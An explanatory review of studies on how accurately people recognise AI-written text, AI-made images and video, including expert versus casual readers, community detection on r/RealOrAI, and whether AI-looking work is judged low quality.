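The best-known study in which people did poorly at recognising AI-written text dates from just before ChatGPT. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants. In the three main experiments, participants read short profiles like those on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru. Half of the profiles were real. The researchers generated the rest with versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT, that they had trained further on thousands of real profiles.

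Participants identified the source 50 to 52% of the time. Offering a bonus for getting at least nine of twelve right made no difference, and neither did telling participants after each answer whether it was correct.

But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would explain, so they must have shared some ideas about how AI writes. They mostly explained their choices by mentioning content (40% of answers), grammar (28%) and tone (24%). They associated family stories and warmth with human writers, and a monotonous style with AI. Jakesch and colleagues then compared the features that made participants suspect AI with those that were actually more common in AI profiles.

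| Feature of the profile | Odds that participants suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Mistakes in grammar | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Unusual word pairs | 4% higher | 33% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Family topics, "I" and "my" | lower | no clear difference |

Participants correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing. They also took grammar mistakes, unusual word pairs and long words as signs of AI, but all three pointed to a human writer. This fits language models' tendency to favour likely words, while people mistype and combine words in odd ways. Family topics and first-person pronouns didn't help participants tell the two apart, because the models had learned from real hosts and daters and produced similar self-descriptions.

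The AI-written profiles did contain signs that people could have used. The researchers had another 1,300 people mark profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without judging who wrote them. Labelling a profile AI-written whenever at least a third of these raters had marked it would have been right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants who judged authorship directly. Those participants did worse because they combined reliable signs with misleading ones.

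In the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues exploited the misleading cues. They trained software to predict which profiles participants would take for human-written, had the models write many new profiles, and kept the highest-scoring fifth. New participants judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with only 51.7% of the profiles written by people. The researchers had selected the profiles that matched readers' idea of a person, without improving the models.

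In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock suggested giving AI a recognisable accent, so that readers could identify it as easily as they recognise a speaker from another region. Chatbots soon developed something like an accent without anyone planning it. In 2023 and 2024, the word "delves" and tidy contrasts were characteristic of their writing.

### Readers who use chatbots to write

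Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well readers could recognise AI-written articles. They took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic, and had chatbots write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and place of publication. Readers labelled each article as human or AI and explained why in a paragraph. They earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so they must have spent roughly four to eight minutes on each.

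The researchers began with five readers. Four of them either didn't use AI or used it only for tasks other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with a similar background, who did about as well. These are the averages for the first 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o:

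| | Recall | False-positive rate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four infrequent users | 56.7% | about 52% | 4.03 |
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 3.3% | 4.39 |

The infrequent users suspected 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, so their suspicion was almost useless as evidence. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, whose suspicions were correct about 97% of the time in a set with equal numbers of AI and human articles.

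The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an AI-written article that the majority judged to be human-written. Nobody had trained these readers or told them which answers were wrong.

Just over half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, with words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next, at 36%, including contrasts and lists of three. The readers also noticed signs that aren't on lists of AI words. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned quotations, because the experts quoted in an AI article tended to speak in the same polished way as the article itself. One reader paid attention to names, and an "Emily" or a "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others observed that journalists repeat "says", while AI switches to "notes" and "explains".

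The infrequent users relied on misleading cues. They suspected any fancy word, whereas the frequent users knew which words AI overused. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, but the test was full of news and science reporting, which is often neutral even when people write it. Like the participants in the profile experiments, they expected people to write more correctly than AI.

### Paraphrased and disguised articles

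Russell and colleagues made the task harder in stages, using 60 new articles each time. They switched the model to Claude, then paraphrased GPT-4o's articles, and then moved to o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study and none of the readers had seen. For the last batch, they paid the five frequent users to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-pro to write articles that a reader following the guidebook would not recognise as AI-written.

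| Who wrote the AI articles | Recall, majority vote | Recall, individual readers | False-positive rate, individual readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

Paraphrasing hardly affected readers' ability to recognise AI-written articles. It made them less confident, with 15% of their judgments of the paraphrased articles given the lowest possible confidence, but most readers still caught nearly all of them. Readers mentioned AI vocabulary even more often when explaining their judgments of the paraphrased articles than of the originals. The paraphrased articles named real people instead of invented ones with names like Emily, but gave them titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists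 do.

The majority vote hides how badly one reader did on the later articles. This reader had recognised 87 to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but recognised only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the disguised ones. The reader had come to rely on contractions, slang and words like "just" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. Another reader, who depended heavily on AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. When the frequent users mistook human articles for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had written "crucial" or "delve".

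The study is strong evidence that some people can recognise AI articles very reliably, but weaker evidence about how many can, because there were only five such people. They used AI for editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they may already have been unusually attentive readers, and the study can't separate the effect of that from their experience with chatbots. All the human-written articles were professional American journalism.

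### Larger groups of readers

In a larger and more varied test, most readers performed much closer to the infrequent users. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them AI-generated, in ten genres. After they removed low-quality responses, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgments were correct. Participants leaned slightly towards calling a text human. They tended to suspect AI when a text seemed monotonous or badly connected, but the reasons they gave had very little relation to whether they were right.

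*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, reports that readers judged correctly whether text was AI-written 58% of the time. That average covers only seven studies of application statements and academic writing, with 178 readers in all, and is weighted by the number of readers in each study. Ramos did not calculate an overall average because the 30 studies were too different. Accuracy ranged from 49.9% for trainee teachers judging school essays to 97% and 99% for two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme.

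Ramos also counted how many results were clearly better than chance, and only 2 of the 24 for text were. The low count is partly due to how the review calculated margins of error, which depended on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two expert poets both picked out the AI poem, but their margin runs from about 34% to 100%, which includes chance. Two readers who were right about a hundred texts each would get the same margin. Many of the 24 results come from studies with 20 readers or fewer, which were very unlikely to meet this standard. The larger studies are more informative, and several of their results were close to 50%. In one, 151 online consumers judged restaurant reviews and were right 53% of the time. In another, however, 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts were right 66% of the time.

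Ramos searched a single database and notes that the search may miss work from fast-moving computer science venues. The experiment by Russell and colleagues is not among the 30.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people can't distinguish AI-made news fragments from human ones, but their evidence is thin. They asked 1,054 people to rate the source of fragments on a scale from machine to human, and found no reliable difference between the ratings of AI and human fragments. However, about 98% of the fragments were AI-made, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. They also report 2,318 judgments, or just over two per person, which is inconsistent with their statement that everyone judged at least five fragments.

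### Can people learn to do it?

Many readers decide by a hunch and look for reasons afterwards. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 people to explain how they judged the authorship of research abstracts, and one replied, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off." Some became uneasy when they heard themselves state their assumptions about human and AI writers. Hunches can still be accurate, but readers seldom learn whether theirs were right.

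Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native Czech speakers, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, a person had written one passage, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source, with instructions to match its style. About half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, but nobody told them which signs to look for.

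Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Each further pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% in the feedback group, while the group without feedback showed no improvement.

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were equally confident on average, but participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most certain, and at the top of the confidence scale they did worse than chance. A few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a backwards rule. Readability was one likely cause. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when participants found the human passage easier to read, which suggests that they took easy reading as a sign of a human writer. With feedback, the odds were only about three times as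 high, so participants had partly unlearned the rule.

Feedback didn't help in the profile experiments, perhaps for two reasons. Participants judged only 12 profiles, one at a time, while the Czech participants saw the two passages side by side and could learn how they differed. The profile experiments also used different models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which copied real profiles closely, so there may have been little to learn. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training people on GPT-3's output raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

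Practice without answers seems to do little. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%, which they call practically negligible.

### Why the results differ

Experience with AI seems to help readers recognise its text if they use it for writing. The Czech participants who used AI more often were no more accurate, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. However, the Czech survey asked how often people used AI for any purpose, and some of the readers who failed in the American study also used it, but not for writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or help with code sees far less of its prose than someone who edits that prose all day. Subject knowledge does not replace this experience. In the studies Ramos reviewed, experienced oral surgeons correctly identified the authorship of surgical manuscripts 54% of the time, and German university lecturers mistook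 36% of human-written academic passages for AI text.

A further test of people who know AI well supports this. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, recruited 19 AI researchers and practitioners to judge texts in their native languages. They averaged 87.6% over 16 sets of texts in nine languages, though one person judged most of the sets alone. The results varied enormously by genre:

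| Texts | What readers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets | One text at a time | 50.1% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | One text at a time | 80.0% |
| Japanese news | Pairs | 86.4% |
| Chinese question-and-answer posts (GPT-4o) | Pairs | 99.6% |
| English peer reviews | Pairs | 99.8% |

Tweets are too short to show many signs of AI writing. Wikipedia articles are also hard to judge, because developers train models on Wikipedia so heavily that the models can reproduce its style and even its content. Peer reviews, essays and answers to questions give writers more freedom, and the AI versions of these were vaguer and more uniform and had fewer names, places and numbers.

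People also do better when they can compare two texts, as most of Wang and colleagues' readers did. Accuracy with pairs therefore overestimates how well people can judge a post online, where they don't see human and AI versions side by side. The frequent ChatGPT users' accuracy is more impressive because they judged texts without such pairs.

Length and reading time matter up to a point. The median participant in the profile experiments spent 14 seconds on each text. In a marketing firm's online quiz, *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, accuracy rose from 55% to 75% as people spent longer reading. This is weak evidence that slowing down helps, because people chose to take the quiz and the slower readers may have been more interested. Length alone isn't enough, since the surgeons' manuscripts ran to about 2,500 words. A reader who abandons an article after one suspicious sentence has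 spent closer to 14 seconds on it than the several minutes that Russell and colleagues paid for.

People also recognise AI more often when they expect it. In a small study of 21 women that Ramos includes, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those without a warning. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize* describes research by Zhu and Molnar in which people read personal messages, such as an apology by text. Those told nothing about the authorship thought as well of the sender as those told that a person wrote the message. Experiments in which participants judge "human or AI?" alert them to the possibility of AI, so they probably overstate how often everyday readers notice it. Readers who already look for signs of AI in everything are more likely to make the opposite mistake and take human writing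 for AI.

Majority voting corrects mistakes that readers don't share. Averaged over all five batches, a single frequent ChatGPT user recognised 87% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected about 6% of the human ones. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would recognise about 98% and wrongly suspect about 0.2%, which is close to what happened. The five looked for different things, so when o1-pro's slang fooled one reader, the other four outvoted that reader. Voting helps weaker readers much less. Five people who are each right 59% of the time would reach about 67% together, and less if they share the same wrong ideas, as the participants in the profile experiments did. Several comments agreeing that a post "sounds like ChatGPT" may therefore all rest on the same mistake.

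### Do these results hold for the models of late 2026?

Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o or older models. The high recall of experienced readers is the result most likely to be out of date, because their most common sign was vocabulary, and GPT-6 Astra uses the well-known AI words less often than people do. The name "Emily" in the first paragraph may no longer mean much either. The reader whom o1-pro fooled is the best available example of how a new model can make a reader's habits unreliable. That reader's recall fell from 93% to 17% from one batch to the next, and nothing in the task would have revealed the drop.

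The low false-positive rate may also have risen. People have started to use AI vocabulary in their own speech, so a reader who still treats "delve" as proof of AI writing will suspect more human writers than before.

Other signs should last longer. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many proposed signs depend on the model or the type of text, but that measures of vocabulary variety worked across all of them. Software can measure this variety more easily than a reader can notice it. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reported that the newest AI models recognise AI text about as well as specialised AI detectors and can often name the company whose model wrote it. Current AI prose therefore still differs from human prose in ways that a careful enough reader could in principle notice, but the profile experiments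 give reason not to assume that people do.

Few tests have measured how well people recognise newer AI-written text, and most are rough. SmarterX describes a New York Times quiz that set passages by Claude Opus 4.5 against ones by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel. More than 86,000 people took it, and they struggled to tell the difference consistently. Critics objected that the passages were only a few sentences long and came without their context, which removes features, such as a sustained argument, that might have given the AI away. In August 2026, dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* covered similar findings for whole stories, in research published by Cambridge University Press. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* examines whether more capable models affect people's accuracy, but with partners in a text chat instead of finished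 writing.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Russell and colleagues with people who write with AI every day judging articles by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that such readers are still better than most, by an unknown and probably smaller margin. There is little reason to expect other readers to do much better than the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured. More people use chatbots daily now than in 2022, which may help them, but the Czech participants who worked with AI more often were no more accurate, and those without feedback didn't improve over the session.

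## How well can people recognise AI-made images and video?

People's accuracy at recognising AI-made images depends heavily on the test. In four tests of still images, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, partly because researchers chose very different images. Participants in the largest of the four were right about three quarters of the time, while players of a Microsoft quiz were right 62% of the time. The best recent test of video also found accuracy of about 62%.

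### The signs people look for

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sorted the visible flaws in AI images of people into five kinds. In early 2024, they tested people online with 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, not counting the easiest images, which more than 90% of people got right.

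The researchers also invited participants to explain their suspicions, and separately looked for flaws in 218 of the harder images.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Explanations that mentioned it | Harder images that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | An extra finger, an overlong neck | 61% | 51% |
| Style | Waxy skin, film-like lighting | 30% | 39% |
| Function | Slack guitar strings, garbled lettering | 21% | 59% |
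| Physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 15% | 9% |
| Social and cultural | A uniform that no army wears | 4% | 6% |

People looked at hands and faces first and paid less attention to objects, although flaws in objects were the most common kind in the harder images. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the explanations also covered easy images, where people may notice a mangled hand before anything else.

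Flaws in objects also take longer to find. Participants correctly identified 72% of the AI images when they saw each one for one second and 82% when they had 20 seconds, and their accuracy improved most on images with flaws in objects. For real photographs, accuracy stopped improving after five seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed is closer to the one-second condition than to the conditions of most experiments.

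### Signs that newer models have weakened

Garbled lettering is probably the sign that has weakened most. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available on 1 October 2026. OpenAI and Alibaba both advertise readable lettering in several languages, on posters and document-style pages, but Wu and colleagues caution that accuracy still varies with the script, font size and layout. Small print in the background may still be worth checking.

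Editing tools have made bad anatomy less useful as a sign of AI generation. A user who notices a sixth finger can ask the generator to fix only the hand. Google's Nano Banana Pro can keep up to five people looking the same across images, so several matching pictures of an event are no longer much evidence that it happened. Some generators also search the web for reference material and can put the correct landmark or official emblem into an invented scene.

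Visible signs of AI generation have lost recall more than precision. A sixth finger is still strong evidence of AI because real photographs almost never show one. But fewer AI images now have one, so five normal fingers are no evidence that an image is a real photograph.

Over-smooth texture was still a useful sign of AI generation in 2025. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 people judged 20 portraits each and were right 85% of the time on average. The portraits were drawn from real photographs and pictures that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. Among phone users, people who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than others, and those who had looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Most of the other signs they reported made no reliable difference. These small gaps are uncertain because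 a reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), found that a fault in the online form had ticked nearly every box for 12% of participants.

The glossy look is also partly a default that comes from developers tuning generators towards images that people rate as attractive. Users can ask for images that look like amateur snapshots instead. Kamali and colleagues added wrinkles and other imperfections to some of their images to make them look like phone photos. Checking for waxy skin therefore mostly catches images whose makers didn't try to hide their use of AI.

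By mid-2026, advice to the public had changed. Caddy (2026) warned in *AI is everywhere* that the old clues were no longer enough. The Polish technology site Spider's Web (2026), in *Łatwo rozpoznasz obraz wygenerowany przez AI. Ma sześć kluczowych cech*, told readers to stop counting fingers and looking for crooked earrings, and to look instead for six features that Australian researchers had identified. Macdonald (2026) reports what is probably the same research in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*. Training people on the right features nearly doubled their accuracy, so it must have started at around 50% or lower.

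Training on the older signs can help too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute course on the five kinds of flaw, with 50 AI images and 7 real ones as examples. Analysts who took it became better at telling AI images from real ones. The AI examples came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and nobody knows how long such training remains useful as generators improve.

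### The "Real or Not" game

Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not" tested people on a broader mixture of images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 287,000 judgments that some 12,500 players made in the first eight days of August 2024. Each game showed 15 images from a pool of about 350 real pictures and 700 AI ones. The researchers deliberately included both easy and hard examples, not only the most deceptive.

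Players correctly identified 62% of all images and 63% of the AI images. About two thirds of the images they saw were AI-made, so calling every image AI would have scored 67%. The published totals imply that players mistook about 41% of the real images for AI. With equal numbers of real and AI images, roughly four in ten of the images they called AI would have been real.

Players' accuracy varied somewhat by type of image, from 59% for landscapes to 65% for people, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues suggest that people are unusually good at reading faces and so notice when something is wrong with one. Kamali and colleagues found portraits harder than full-length figures, which is compatible with this because they tested only images of people. A single face against a blurred background has fewer places for a flaw to appear.

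Players did worse than chance in two categories. One was faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Players misjudged these 55% of the time, according to Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip*. Developers had trained the networks on amateur snapshots, so the faces lacked the studio polish that many people associate with AI. The other category was real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. Most of such a picture is still a genuine photograph, so, as with AI-edited text, neither "real" nor "AI-made" fully describes it.

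### Why scores on images differ so much

Some of the gap between the highest and lowest results comes from how researchers select images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) used 120 real and Midjourney images chosen to be difficult, and 165 users were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim's participants had an easier task because all the real portraits came from one collection and all the AI portraits came from two generators, so participants could learn what each source looked like. They were also given the answers to four practice images first.

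Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 AI images from more than 3,000 attempts. To measure the effect of this selection, they reused 39 of the prompts and kept every image that came out. The images they had originally picked were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Someone who posts AI images in bulk without checking them is therefore easier to catch than someone who generates a dozen and posts the best one.

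How often people recognise AI images also depends on which model made them. Participants in Kim and Kim's test recognised 89% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits. One study in Ramos's review found that people recognised 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev.

Accuracy also varies with the viewer's device and age. Kim and Kim found that people on computers scored 3.7 points higher than people on phones. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or about 18 points over thirty years. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, perhaps because a larger picture makes up for weaker eyesight, although the study didn't test this.

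### Video

People were about as accurate in the best recent test of video as in the "Real or Not" game. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. In November 2025, participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, and showed no overall bias towards either answer.

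Participants expected to get 62% right on average, which was almost exactly what they scored, but few individuals judged themselves accurately. The weakest quarter predicted 59% and scored 45%, while the strongest quarter predicted 64% and scored 82%. People who said they used AI tools more, or knew more about AI, performed better, but they overestimated themselves by more than others did.

Participants who were more confident than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share videos they thought were AI-generated. The study can't show that overconfidence caused either choice, but it could plausibly lead someone who mistakes a real video for AI not to share it.

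Some AI video is much harder to recognise than average. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video judge 18 real clips and 18 AI clips.

| Clips | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AI, animated from a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI, extending a real video beyond its frame | 49% |
| AI, made from a written description | 43% |

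Each kind of AI video had only six clips and was made with a different program, so the table can't separate the effect of the technique from that of the software. On average, participants answered "real" slightly more often than "AI", which doesn't support the general bias towards suspecting AI that Sarfraz and colleagues report. The exception was natural scenery, where viewers recognised only 48% of the real clips as real.

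### The r/RealOrAI study

All these experiments tested people one at a time. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, whose members try to work out together whether pictures, videos and audio clips are AI-made. Anyone who calls something AI must give a reason. In some posts, the poster already knows the answer and is testing the others. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the answer and a score for how strongly the commenters suspected AI.

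Between May 2025 and April 2026, 285 such posts had both a known answer and a score. The community was right about 72.3% of them. Its recall was 79.8% and its precision 63.3%, so more than a third of its accusations were wrong. It called 55 real items AI and missed 24 AI items. The published figures make it possible to reconstruct the mistakes for each type of post:

| Type of post | Real items | Called AI | AI items | Called real |
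|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 105 | 34 | 74 | 16 |
| Videos | 23 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| Digital art | 23 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| No type given | 15 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| All | 166 | 55 | 119 | 24 |

Among the named types, photos were the hardest on Elmas's combined measure of precision and recall. But they scored only about one point lower than digital art, and the groups other than photos are small.

The community also became more suspicious over the year, and the odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI item rose at a similar rate, though that estimate is less certain, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly. In three of the months between November 2025 and March 2026, commenters' average suspicion of real items reached 46 to 51%. Elmas can't tell whether better generators, changing habits in the forum or a different mixture of posts caused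 the rise in suspicion.

These figures come from items that posters chose as challenges, so they don't describe an ordinary feed. The forum's rules require that each item could plausibly be either real or AI-made, which leaves out the obvious AI images and unremarkable holiday photos that make up much of a normal feed. Only 37% of these posters told the bot the answer, and they may differ from the rest. The 42% share of AI items also reflects what people find amusing to post as a puzzle.

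### Appearance and origin

Elmas used several language models to classify 10,745 comments that gave a reason. In 70.5% of them, the commenter pointed to something visible or audible, such as a blurred edge or an odd movement. Only 3.9% mentioned checking where the item came from, for instance with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online.

Commenters who checked an item's origin judged it to be AI in 32% of cases, compared with 53% for all commenters. Those who cited their own expertise in the subject, such as nurses or horse owners, also tended to judge items real. Both groups seem to have largely been defending genuine items against other people's suspicions.

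People often used the same visual sign to argue either that an item was AI or that it was real. Comments that mentioned lettering or fine detail were as likely as the average comment to conclude that an item was AI, because some people pointed to garbled words and others argued that readable words proved the item was real. Generators can now produce readable lettering, so readable words no longer show that an item is real. Film grain and signs of wear, which people cited almost exclusively as evidence that something was real, are unreliable for the same reason.

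In February 2026, the bot began adding a short summary of the commenters' reasons. Elmas found that 20.6% of 821 summaries mentioned checking where the content came from, about five times the share among individual comments. Elmas's explanation is that one commenter who finds the original source can settle a discussion. A summary covers many comments, so it should mention most reasons more often than a single comment does, but about the same share of summaries and individual comments mentioned appearance.

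A weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the summaries came from posts by people who wanted to know the answer, whereas the comments also came from challenges, where the rules forbid giving the answer away. Links to the original source may have been more welcome where people wanted help. Elmas also had too few summaries of challenge posts to measure whether those that mentioned an origin were more accurate.

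Commenters seemed to judge posts more accurately as a group when more of them gave reasons. Individually, those who gave reasons were right 66% of the time. Their majority was right on 85% of posts with at least four reasoned verdicts but only 45% of posts with three, mostly because two suspicious people could outvote the third. Both majority figures come from fewer than 30 posts, and later commenters could read earlier comments.

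### Real photographs and human art taken for AI

The "Real or Not" game included a genuine photograph from the United States National Archives of American troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter. Only 12.6% of the players who saw it judged it to be real, the lowest score of any image in the game. The light and colours are unusual, and a fast shutter made the spinning rotor blades look frozen. This is an ordinary effect of photography, but a viewer who didn't know about shutter speeds could mistake it for an AI error.

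Only three of the more than 1,000 images in the game scored below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the same archives. The AI images that players most often took for real scored slightly higher. Professional photographers seek out dramatic light and rare moments, so their best work can resemble the polished style that people associate with AI.

People also mistake human-made art for AI work. In the r/RealOrAI challenges, the community judged 5 of the 23 human-made digital artworks to be AI-generated. These mistakes did no harm, because the posters knew the answers and expected some errors. In politics, a false accusation can help the accuser. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who publicly and wrongly claimed that an authentic photograph of his opponent was AI-generated.

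### An AI illustration beside an article

Many blog posts and newsletters now open with a generic AI illustration instead of a stock photo, and readers often recognise the style. Roca and colleagues found that players identified images by DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion more easily than some others, and assumed that the public had got used to their over-refined look. But their game used realistic pictures, and the evidence on illustrations is thin and mixed. Users of r/RealOrAI were right about 29 of 38 works of digital art, while most participants in a small study that Ramos reviewed couldn't tell AI-made abstract wallpapers from human designs.

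Correctly recognising an AI-made picture gives a reader only indirect evidence about the text. Nobody seems to have measured how often articles with AI illustrations also have AI-written text, or whether they are worse than other articles. The strength of the evidence depends on how often people who write their own text use AI illustrations. Suppose AI wrote 30 of the 100 posts on a site, and 18 of those 30 have an AI illustration. If 14 of the 70 human-written posts also have one, then 18 of the 32 posts with AI illustrations (56%) are AI-written. If 42 of the human-written posts have one, the share is 18 of 60 (30%), the same as for the whole site, so the illustration is no evidence of whether AI wrote the text.

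A careful writer can have good reasons to use an AI-made picture. Many publishing platforms display posts with pictures more prominently, and a writer who can't draw or pay an illustrator has few other options. A generic stock photo was never evidence of careful thought either. But a writer who accepts a picture with garbled labels may have checked the text no more carefully, which is a reason to read the first few paragraphs critically.

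A made-up picture matters much more when it is part of an article's evidence than when it is decoration, such as a scene above an essay on loneliness. A made-up photograph of a flood in a news report is a false claim about the world, however well the rest is written. The same applies to a made-up diagram of where to prune a rose bush or how to wire a plug.

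## Does looking AI-made mean that a piece is poor?

A reader who correctly recognises AI work still has to decide whether it is worth any time. Judgements of quality are harder to test than judgements of origin, because researchers can record who or what made a piece but have no such record of whether it is good. Readers' opinions are only a partial substitute, since many people mark a piece down as soon as they suspect AI.

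### What makes a text read as slop

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. They sorted the answers into seven faults, and irrelevance was the most common, mentioned by nine people. Professional copy-editors then checked for these faults in short answers to search queries and in human and AI versions of the news articles from the study by Russell and colleagues. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop and then highlighted the faulty passages.

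Three editors did most of this work, and all three read the same 55 texts. On the yes-or-no question, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much rarer than the other, but an alternative measure gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors did agree on where the problems were. In the news articles, 64 to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's.

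They also agreed about some faults much more than others. On the scale below, 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Fault | What the editors marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Wrong or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided language, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 |
| Low density | Little content for the length | 0.55 |
| Poor coherence | Badly organised sentences or paragraphs | 0.51 |
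| Irrelevance | Material that is off the point | 0.24 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly formal language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |

Each of the seven made an editor more likely to call a text slop. The best predictors were irrelevance, low density and tone, and the editors agreed poorly about two of those, which probably explains much of their disagreement over the label. The best predictors also varied with the type of text. Factual errors and poor structure predicted the label best for search answers, whereas thin or off-topic material mattered more in news.

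People can commit all seven faults without AI, and Shaib and colleagues note that not all AI text reads as slop. Of the seven, only tone and structure overlap much with the style markers that readers look for. All three editors marked the tone of a sentence that described the word "witch" as "not merely a word but an archetype", a contrast that many readers would also take as a sign of AI. But readers need several paragraphs to tell whether an article is thin or off the point, so someone who stops at the first "delve" can't yet judge the faults that matter most.

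GPT-5 could not reproduce the editors' judgments either. Given the same instructions, it called 8% of the texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and its choices matched theirs no better than chance.

### When readers blame AI for a bad book

Some readers instead decide that a book is bad and then conclude that AI wrote it. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as accusing a book of being AI-written. Dibia checked those 38 by hand and found that two made no such accusation.

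In the Generative AI category, 13 of 37 critical reviews (35.1%) alleged AI authorship, and all 13 concerned only three books. The rate was below 6% in every other category. Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more than other critical reviewers about shallow content and poor presentation, and less about matters such as misleading titles.

When readers complained strongly in a review that a book's content was shallow, they also blamed AI in 13.0% of cases if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may really contain more AI text, or the topic may put the idea into readers' heads, and Dibia can't separate the two explanations.

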